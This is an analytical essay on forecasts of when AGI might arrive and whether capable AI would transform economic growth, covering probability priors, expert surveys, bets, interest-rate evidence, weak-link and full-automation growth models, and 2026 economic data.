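There were 70 years without AGI from 1956 to 2026, and 74 remain until the end of 2100. That gives a 71/145, or 49 percent, chance of no AGI by then, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is about 51 percent.

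The rule has an absurd consequence, however. It implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent. Davidson therefore lets the user choose the starting chance. If it is 1 in N, the formula in its simplest version becomes:

P(no success in the next m years) = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

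Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice for N is 300, which gives a 369/443, or 83 percent, chance of no AGI by 2100, and so a 17 percent chance of AGI by then.

| Starting chance per year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | AGI by the end of 2036 | AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12 percent | 51 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 6 percent | 30 percent |
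| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 3 percent | 17 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 1 percent | 6 percent |

Seventy years of failure only lower a starting chance of 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the answer depends almost entirely on the starting chance. Davidson looked at several kinds of comparable project, including 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, which took a median of 75 years. On its own, that would suggest a starting chance of about 1 in 76. But this list leaves out projects that people gave up or are still working on. Davidson calls all his arguments for the starting chance "fairly weak" and accepts anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

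Counting trials by effort instead of years raises the estimated probability of AGI arriving soon. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used to develop AI, a decade of rapid growth contains many trials. In 2021, counting this way raised Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 15 percent. His overall forecast combined several ways of counting and assigned an initial 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

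One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson points out a more practical limitation: the method deliberately ignores how close current systems are to AGI. That was reasonable for a starting point in 2021, but by 2026 it leaves out most of the relevant evidence. The method still counters the argument that 70 years of failure show AGI must be far away. Even someone who started with a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise used the 1 in 300 figure, should have raised that chance to only about 12 percent by now.

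### Ten conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) get a much lower figure by listing what has to happen first. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance at about 10 to 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require deployment at scale by 2043.

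| Condition | Chance by 2043, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60 percent |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40 percent |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16 percent |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60 percent |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and power | 46 percent |
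| Regulation does not derail progress | 70 percent |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90 percent |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70 percent |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90 percent |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95 percent |

The product is 0.4 percent. A low result is hard to avoid when the list of conditions is long, since even ten conditions that are each 79 percent likely have a joint chance of less than 10 percent.

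The usual objection is that the conditions are correlated. A breakthrough that helped AI learn faster would probably also make it cheaper to run, improve robots and attract money for chip factories. If the first five figures were each condition's chance taken alone, and the conditions were as correlated as possible, their joint chance would be 16 percent, the chance of the least likely one, rather than the 1 percent that multiplying them gives.

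Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. Each of their figures assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, and they say they would otherwise have given the expansion of chip production a much lower chance than 46 percent. Critics therefore have to show that this adjustment was too small, and there are signs that it was. The chance they give of war derailing progress depends heavily on China invading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan would probably matter less in a world that had massively expanded chip production. The first and third conditions also overlap, because better algorithms need less compute and so cost less to run.

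The list also includes events that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments or AI taking over much of AI research. If such events had even a 3 percent chance of causing AI to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, they would add about three percentage points to the forecast probability, seven times the original estimate.

By December 2026 the first three conditions look considerably more likely than they did in 2023. Mathematical results from 2026 make it harder to doubt that researchers can find the necessary algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn quickly, since people learn many skills through years of feedback. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person, but AI has not yet been shown to learn a job over months.

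Their pessimism about cost came from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match it. OpenAI's October proofs cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. At $25 an hour, $1,000 pays for 40 hours of human work, and mathematicians had worked on many of those problems for far longer without solving them.

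Chip production is growing quickly too, but robots still lag. The last five conditions have less to do with technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better AI to make war and regulation more likely, although faster technical progress would also leave less time for either to cause a delay. For example, raising the probabilities of the first three conditions to 90, 70 and 60 percent and that of chip production to 70 percent, with everything else unchanged, gives an overall probability of about 6 percent, 15 times the original figure.

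### Early promises and AI winters

Many early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. The 1996 computer proof about Boolean algebras might count as the theorem, and the proofs of 2026 certainly do. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted in 1967 that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

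AI has gone through two funding slumps, which people in the field call the AI winters. In 1966 an American government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for Britain's science funders. Both governments cut their support. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, but these were brittle and expensive to maintain. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 well short of its goals.

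This record is a good reason to distrust a researcher who confidently promises AGI in twenty years. It is weaker evidence about how far away AGI is now, because the early optimists badly underestimated the computing power they would need. Computers in 1957 performed at most tens of thousands of operations a second. An H100 chip performs about a hundred billion times as many, and that speed is roughly what Carlsmith thinks a brain needs.

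Predictions about what AI could not do also have a poor record, especially recently. In mathematics, AI has quickly passed its supposed limits. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that people complained in 2023 that a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that it could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest. Two years later, OpenAI's system found its Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours.

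AI systems were already passing supposed limits before language models. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a lecture at CBMM, an MIT research centre, includes a chart showing that AI took until 2015 to reach human level on a benchmark from 1998, and generally took less time on later ones. But people also once thought chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. When AI passes a supposed limit, that disproves the claim that it couldn't, but doesn't show how many limits remain.

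### How recent forecasts have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median rose to 21 percent for 2050 and 75 percent for 2100. The experts gave 3, 46 and 85 percent for the same years.

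Participants in the tournament also forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and they gave only a 5 percent chance that it would happen before 2035. Leading models now easily meet the question-answering and programming conditions. The forecast hasn't been proved wrong, but it would be surprising if the other two conditions remained unmet until 2060.

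The superforecasters' answers also depended on the definition of AGI. In the tournament, they gave a 21 percent chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050. In a later survey, they gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, but that question required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change.

Predictions of test scores are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier study, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In a survey at the end of 2025, the institute's standing panel also underestimated progress. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent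 by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of problems.

That set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve five. One reader pointed out that the previous four leading models had each solved one problem, but three different problems between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked. Even so, a model reached the five-year forecast within weeks, and under the institute's rules the final result can't be lower. The panel's forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60 percent by 2030.

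People who followed AI more closely did better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 volunteers, most of them junior AI professionals.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
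| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4 percent | 2 percent | about 0.6 percent |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, though some were too high and others too low. The volunteers did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory, where they expected far too little revenue and too much public concern. Part of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was several months out of date, but Epoch AI thinks that even an up-to-date figure would have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

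The volunteers' success at predicting benchmarks doesn't show that HLMI will arrive in 2030, their median date, although AI Futures Project remarks that it would "naively" suggest the world is on track for that. Volunteers who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks equally well.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, giving three-to-one odds, that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own, a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt stood to win $250 or lose $750, so the bet made sense for him only if he gave AI less than a 25 percent chance. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new results. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon.

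Litt told Be Giant that he had expected an AI that could produce one such paper to be able to produce any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics, using superhuman skills to make up for the human ones they lacked. Besiroglu, who won the bet, didn't believe AGI was imminent either. He and his colleague Ege Erdil had appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in the episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

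### Patel and Erdil

Patel and Erdil watched the same events of 2026 and still disagree about the next few years. Patel, long cautious, gave a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040 in an interview on the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

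Some of his evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the 10 percent of researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

Patel's main argument is that mathematics is a preview of AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore improve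 AI a great deal without a deep theory.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), his median date for full automation is 2040. The main disagreement is over whether AI could explosively increase its own abilities through better software alone, with the supply of chips and real-world data roughly fixed. Each improvement would have to make the next one easy enough to find for progress to continue through many tenfold gains. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak, and gives such an explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50 percent.

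Patel's analogy fits the parts of AI research that consist of small experiments with a clear score. But checking a mathematical proof takes little time or computing power, while testing whether a method improves the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel accepts that current models lack abilities that most jobs need. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. He expects AI researchers, who will increasingly be AIs themselves, to develop the missing abilities.

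Erdil is a sceptic only by comparison. He has shortened his estimate from about thirty years to fourteen, and the 10 to 20 percent chance he gives such an explosion by 2029 is higher than in most of the forecasts in this section. He also made predictions that are easy to check. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

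### What interest rates and share prices show

Investors make forecasts too, and lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their expectations about AI should show up in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders would demand higher interest. A simple version of the standard formula is:

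real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of catastrophe

γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth at 2 percent and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3 percent after inflation. If investors expected growth of 10 percent a year, the rate would be 11 percent.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which each household's share of the future AI workforce depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before the arrival, compared with about 3 percent if households did not compete for wealth.

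Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. Low rates alone can't show which is true. Investors have failed to anticipate large changes before, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone gains little by betting on it, because the bet could never be paid.

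Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory itself, on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings things nobody can buy today, such as extra decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, which would push rates down.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields, the interest that bonds pay, reacted to major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US government yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around each release, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both. It can't show whether the extreme outcome investors had in mind was dying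 or having everything they want, because a bond would be useless to them in either case.

The result looks much less reliable in a larger sample of models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models, which stay under their developer's control, and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. Both kinds use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one would make transformative AI more likely and the other less likely. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

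Share prices are harder still to interpret, because an economic boom could leave them unchanged or even lower them. In a simple model, a share is worth its next yearly dividend divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. A $4 dividend, a required return of 7 percent and growth of 3 percent give a price of $100. If AI raises growth to 8 percent and the required return rises to 12 percent, the price stays at $100. If the required return rises to 14 percent instead, the price falls to about $67.

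Conversely, Andrews and Farboodi point out that AI companies could become very profitable by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, without making the economy grow much faster. An investor who pays a high price for Nvidia shares is betting on Nvidia's profits and need not believe in AGI.

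## Whether capable AI transforms the economy

Very capable AI might not make the economy grow much faster. People and organisations take years to adopt new technology, and cheap machines do little to speed up work that still needs people. But some growth theorists calculate that AI able to do all work would make the economy grow many times faster. Much of the disagreement is about how much work would be left for people, and for how long.

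### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument that adoption will be slow. Their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, from April 2025, distinguishes between invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people and firms deciding to use the products), each with its own speed limits. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and adoption means convincing law firms to use the tool throughout their work. A developer can improve its model every few months, but the law firms still have to decide who checks the tool's answers, who is liable for its mistakes and what to charge for work that used to take many hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects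 to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor kept this position in 2026, but in July Narayanan said the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Many people who forecast rapid change expect it to come from such self-improvement. Narayanan also compared the scale of AI's effects to that of the industrial revolution, so he and Kapoor still expect a transformation, but a slow one.

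In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a nonprofit, STABL, that will study what holds back AI's effects. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They think most people stop at that point, when it would be more useful to ask how to make the trials faster. If people can remove such bottlenecks, the history of earlier technologies is a less reliable guide to how long the transformation will take.

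### Weak links

Slow adoption only delays the effects of AI. Some economists think the effects will be limited even after adoption, because production involves many tasks and machines won't be able to do all of them.

Suppose each unit of a product takes one hour of design and one hour of assembly, and a company has 100 workers. With half of them on each task, it makes 50 units an hour. If design no longer takes any labor but people still have to do the assembly, all 100 workers can assemble, and output doubles to 100 units an hour. Further improvements in design can't raise it beyond that. If the designers can't learn to assemble, output stays at 50.

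If a share s of the work becomes free and workers move to the rest, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level.

| Share of work that becomes free | Highest possible output | Extra growth per year if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 times the original | less than 0.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 2.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 8 percent |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 17 percent |
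| 100 percent | no limit from labour | no limit from labour |

Bottlenecks still allow a lot of growth. Automating half of all work over 30 years would more than double the growth rate of the United States, which has averaged about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. But the largest gains come when machines take over the last few tasks.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near that much more productive. He concludes that growth will speed up only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

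Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents Jones's essay as a case for modest growth in the medium term. But Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate. He also warns that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to damage one link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. AI could therefore change society a great deal before it has a visible effect on growth figures.

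Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this argument. In its simplest form, their model of production is:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Here σ is below 1, so every task is essential. Even with infinite output from every other task, total output would only equal the output of the scarcest one.

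Jones and Tonetti then used the model to explain American growth since 1950. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so most growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private businesses' total factor productivity, the output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain, would have grown 87 percent less. These results depend on data about which tasks businesses automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti got the data by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic".

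They also simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Income can't become infinite, so the model stops being usable by then. Growth in the fast simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will happen sooner.

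Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says the two camps differ largely because economists take weak links so seriously. But both these simulations contain weak links, and one still ends in explosive growth. How fast machines take over the remaining tasks matters at least as much as whether weak links exist.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity over ten years. The method is a short multiplication:

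gain over ten years ≈ share of work affected × average saving on that work

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about a fifth of the work in the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for a little under a quarter of that within ten years, or about 4.6 percent of all work. Early experiments with tools like ChatGPT suggested that AI would cut the total cost of such work by roughly 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year.

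The arithmetic is sound, but both inputs describe the AI of about 2023, so the result is best read as an estimate of what that AI would do if it hardly improved. If AI instead affected 30 percent of work and saved 30 percent of its cost, the gain would be 9 percent over the decade, or almost 0.9 percent a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with other assumptions and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The method also leaves out any effect of AI on research, so it can't rule out the faster growth that other economists expect from automated research.

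### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed survey on AI and growth between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average to complete.

It used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, like those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person.

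On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent chance. The growth figures below are median forecasts of annual growth in American output, averaged over five years.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' average probability | 38.6 percent | 47.4 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Economists, growth in 2025–2029 | 2.0 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Economists, growth in 2045–2049 | 2.0 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent |
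| AI experts, growth in 2045–2049 | 2.6 percent | 4.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters, growth in 2045–2049 | 2.2 percent | 2.6 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public, growth in 2045–2049 | 2.2 percent | 3.0 percent | 4.5 percent |

Without assuming any scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5 percent in both periods, barely above the recent average of 2.4 percent but higher than most official forecasts. Even rapid progress would bring growth only to 3.5 percent, less than the 4.06 percent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

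The economists expected larger changes in work and wealth. If AI progressed rapidly, the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of the country's wealth, up from 71 percent, and workers would receive 45 percent of national output, down from 55 percent.

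The growth forecast for the rapid scenario is surprisingly low, implying an economy in 2050 about 40 percent larger than in the slow scenario. By the formula for weak links, AI could produce the same gain by making about 30 percent of work free. Yet in this scenario AI can do most cognitive and physical tasks in 2030. Some of the gap makes sense, because a machine that costs as much as a person isn't free, and because the economists expected many people to stop working instead of moving to the remaining tasks.

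To explain the rest, the economists most often cited slow adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. These are reasonable grounds for expecting low growth by 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had almost twenty years to adopt machines that can do most jobs. Karger and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

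The median also doesn't show how unsure the economists were. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be at least 7 percent a year. No group's median forecast was close to the 30 percent a year that some writers on AI consider possible.

The survey closed before the AI results of the summer and autumn, but those results might not change the economists' growth forecasts much. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would still expect only 3.5 percent growth. LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, up from 10 percent. The forecast for growth after rapid progress was about the same, at 3.0 percent for 2025–2029.

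### Whether the disagreement is about AI or the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI will improve accounted for only 0.3 percent.

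One survey concludes that economists disagree mostly about AI's economic effects rather than about the chance of rapid progress. This is true of the economists surveyed, but partly because they expected small effects. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that difference changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points.

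The same paper includes an invented example with two forecasters. One expects growth of 8 percent after rapid AI progress and gives such progress a 40 percent chance, while the other expects 6 percent and gives it a 10 percent chance. In this example, disagreement about AI contributes more than three times as much variation as disagreement about the economy. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth. The scenarios are also broad, so two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may have very different machines in mind, and the method would count some of that difference as disagreement about the economy.

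### If machines can do all the work

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of what happens when machines can replace people in every task. Trammell later helped write the survey by Karger and colleagues, so he knows the economists' objections well.

At present, machines and workers need each other, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If machines can do everything that workers do, the simplest model of production becomes:

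Y = AK + BL

K is the quantity of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivity. In this model, machines can produce more machines without more workers. Suppose machines produce 30 percent of their own value each year, their owners reinvest half of that, and 5 percent of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 10 percent a year, even with no new inventions. Output soon grows almost as fast, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. If inventors also keep raising A, growth speeds up.

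Land and other natural resources would slow this down, because nobody can build more of them. In the long run, growth settles at:

growth = rate of technological progress / share of income that goes to things investment can't increase

Labour is currently the main input that investment cannot increase, and it earns about 67 percent of income. Dividing technological progress of 1 percent a year by that share gives growth of 1.5 percent a year. If machines replaced labour, natural resources would be the only such input left. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. With a share of 5 percent, the same rate of progress would give growth of 20 percent a year.

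Automating research as well would speed up growth further, since machines could then design better machines. Trammell and Korinek are less sure that automating research alone would be enough, because other limits on research might remain. They don't estimate how likely any of this is. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a 2024 review of the arguments, gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu's main doubts concerned regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want.

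These models are consistent with the theory of weak links. No weak link needs a person when machines can do every task, but the explosion stops if even one essential task still does. The models also don't directly contradict the economists' forecasts, because AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most tasks rather than all of them. That difference has a very large effect, as the table of automated shares shows.

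Some work might always need people, because customers want a person to do it. Anton Korinek lists childcare, sport, religious services and oversight of AI as possibilities. Measured growth might then stay modest, as people spent a growing share of their income on the few things machines couldn't provide. But society would still be very different from today's if nearly everything else had become almost free.

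Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't require a sudden leap in AI. If people can build machines that do all work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make the machines worth buying. For example, a machine that cost $1 million a year would be far more expensive than a worker who earned $60,000. If the machine's price stayed the same and wages rose by 2 percent a year, the machine would become cheaper than the worker after about 142 years. This is a strong argument against the idea that general AI could exist indefinitely without transforming the economy, unless people ban its use or wages stop rising, but it doesn't help predict whether the transformation will start this decade.

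### The economic data so far

American growth has been fast, but most of the evidence doesn't suggest that AI has transformed how much each worker produces. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That is higher than the economists forecast for rapid AI progress, but they forecast five-year averages, and this was a single quarter. Axios reported that the upward revision reflected consumer spending and investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive.

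Productivity is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour than a year before, at the low end of its two-year range. The economists in the survey had forecast average productivity growth for 2025–2029 of 2.0 percent if AI progress was slow, 2.5 percent if it was moderate and 3.2 percent if it was rapid. So far the figure is closest to the slow forecast, even though AI has improved very quickly. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points would be far too small to detect in data that vary this much from year to year.

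Workers' share of income has fallen, as Trammell and Korinek would expect. *International Business Times* reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share began declining gradually long before chatbots existed, so AI can't be the only cause.

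The clearest signs of change are in employment, especially for the young. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other jobs. In their August 2026 update, employment of these young workers was 19 percent below that of their peers. But Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found similar declines largely regardless of whether firms had adopted AI. Another study found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages had not fallen.

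White-collar work as a whole has also shrunk. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November that the United States had lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The economists in the survey had expected white-collar workers' share of the labour force to rise slightly by 2030. The November report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs, and mentions AI only as a possible cause. If AI is responsible, it has affected who gets hired well before having any clear effect on productivity.

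## Economic growth and population without transformative AI

If machines never take over most work, living standards will keep depending on people's ideas. The world's population will probably start shrinking this century. Growth theorists have modeled how this could affect the supply of new ideas, and their results are gloomier than the official forecasts, which mostly extrapolate from recent growth.

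### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

Semi-endogenous growth theory holds that lasting growth in living standards depends on a growing number of people producing ideas. It starts from the fact that every farmer in the world can use an idea such as crop rotation at the same time, unlike a physical object such as a tractor. One person's idea can therefore raise everybody's income, and more people can have more ideas.

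Charles Jones, whose work on weak links came later, published an early version of the theory in 1995. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a simple form of it:

income per person = A^σ

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, and N is the number of people producing them. In this simple form, everyone has ideas while working, so N is also the population. σ measures how much ideas raise income, and α is a constant that sets the scale. λ is usually below 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. β measures how much harder it gets to raise A by another 1 percent as A grows. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep income growing at the same rate forever.

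If β is above zero, A can grow at a steady rate only if N^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. That requires:

λ × growth rate of N = β × growth rate of A

Income per person grows σ times as fast as A, so in the long run:

growth of income per person = (λσ/β) × growth in the number of researchers

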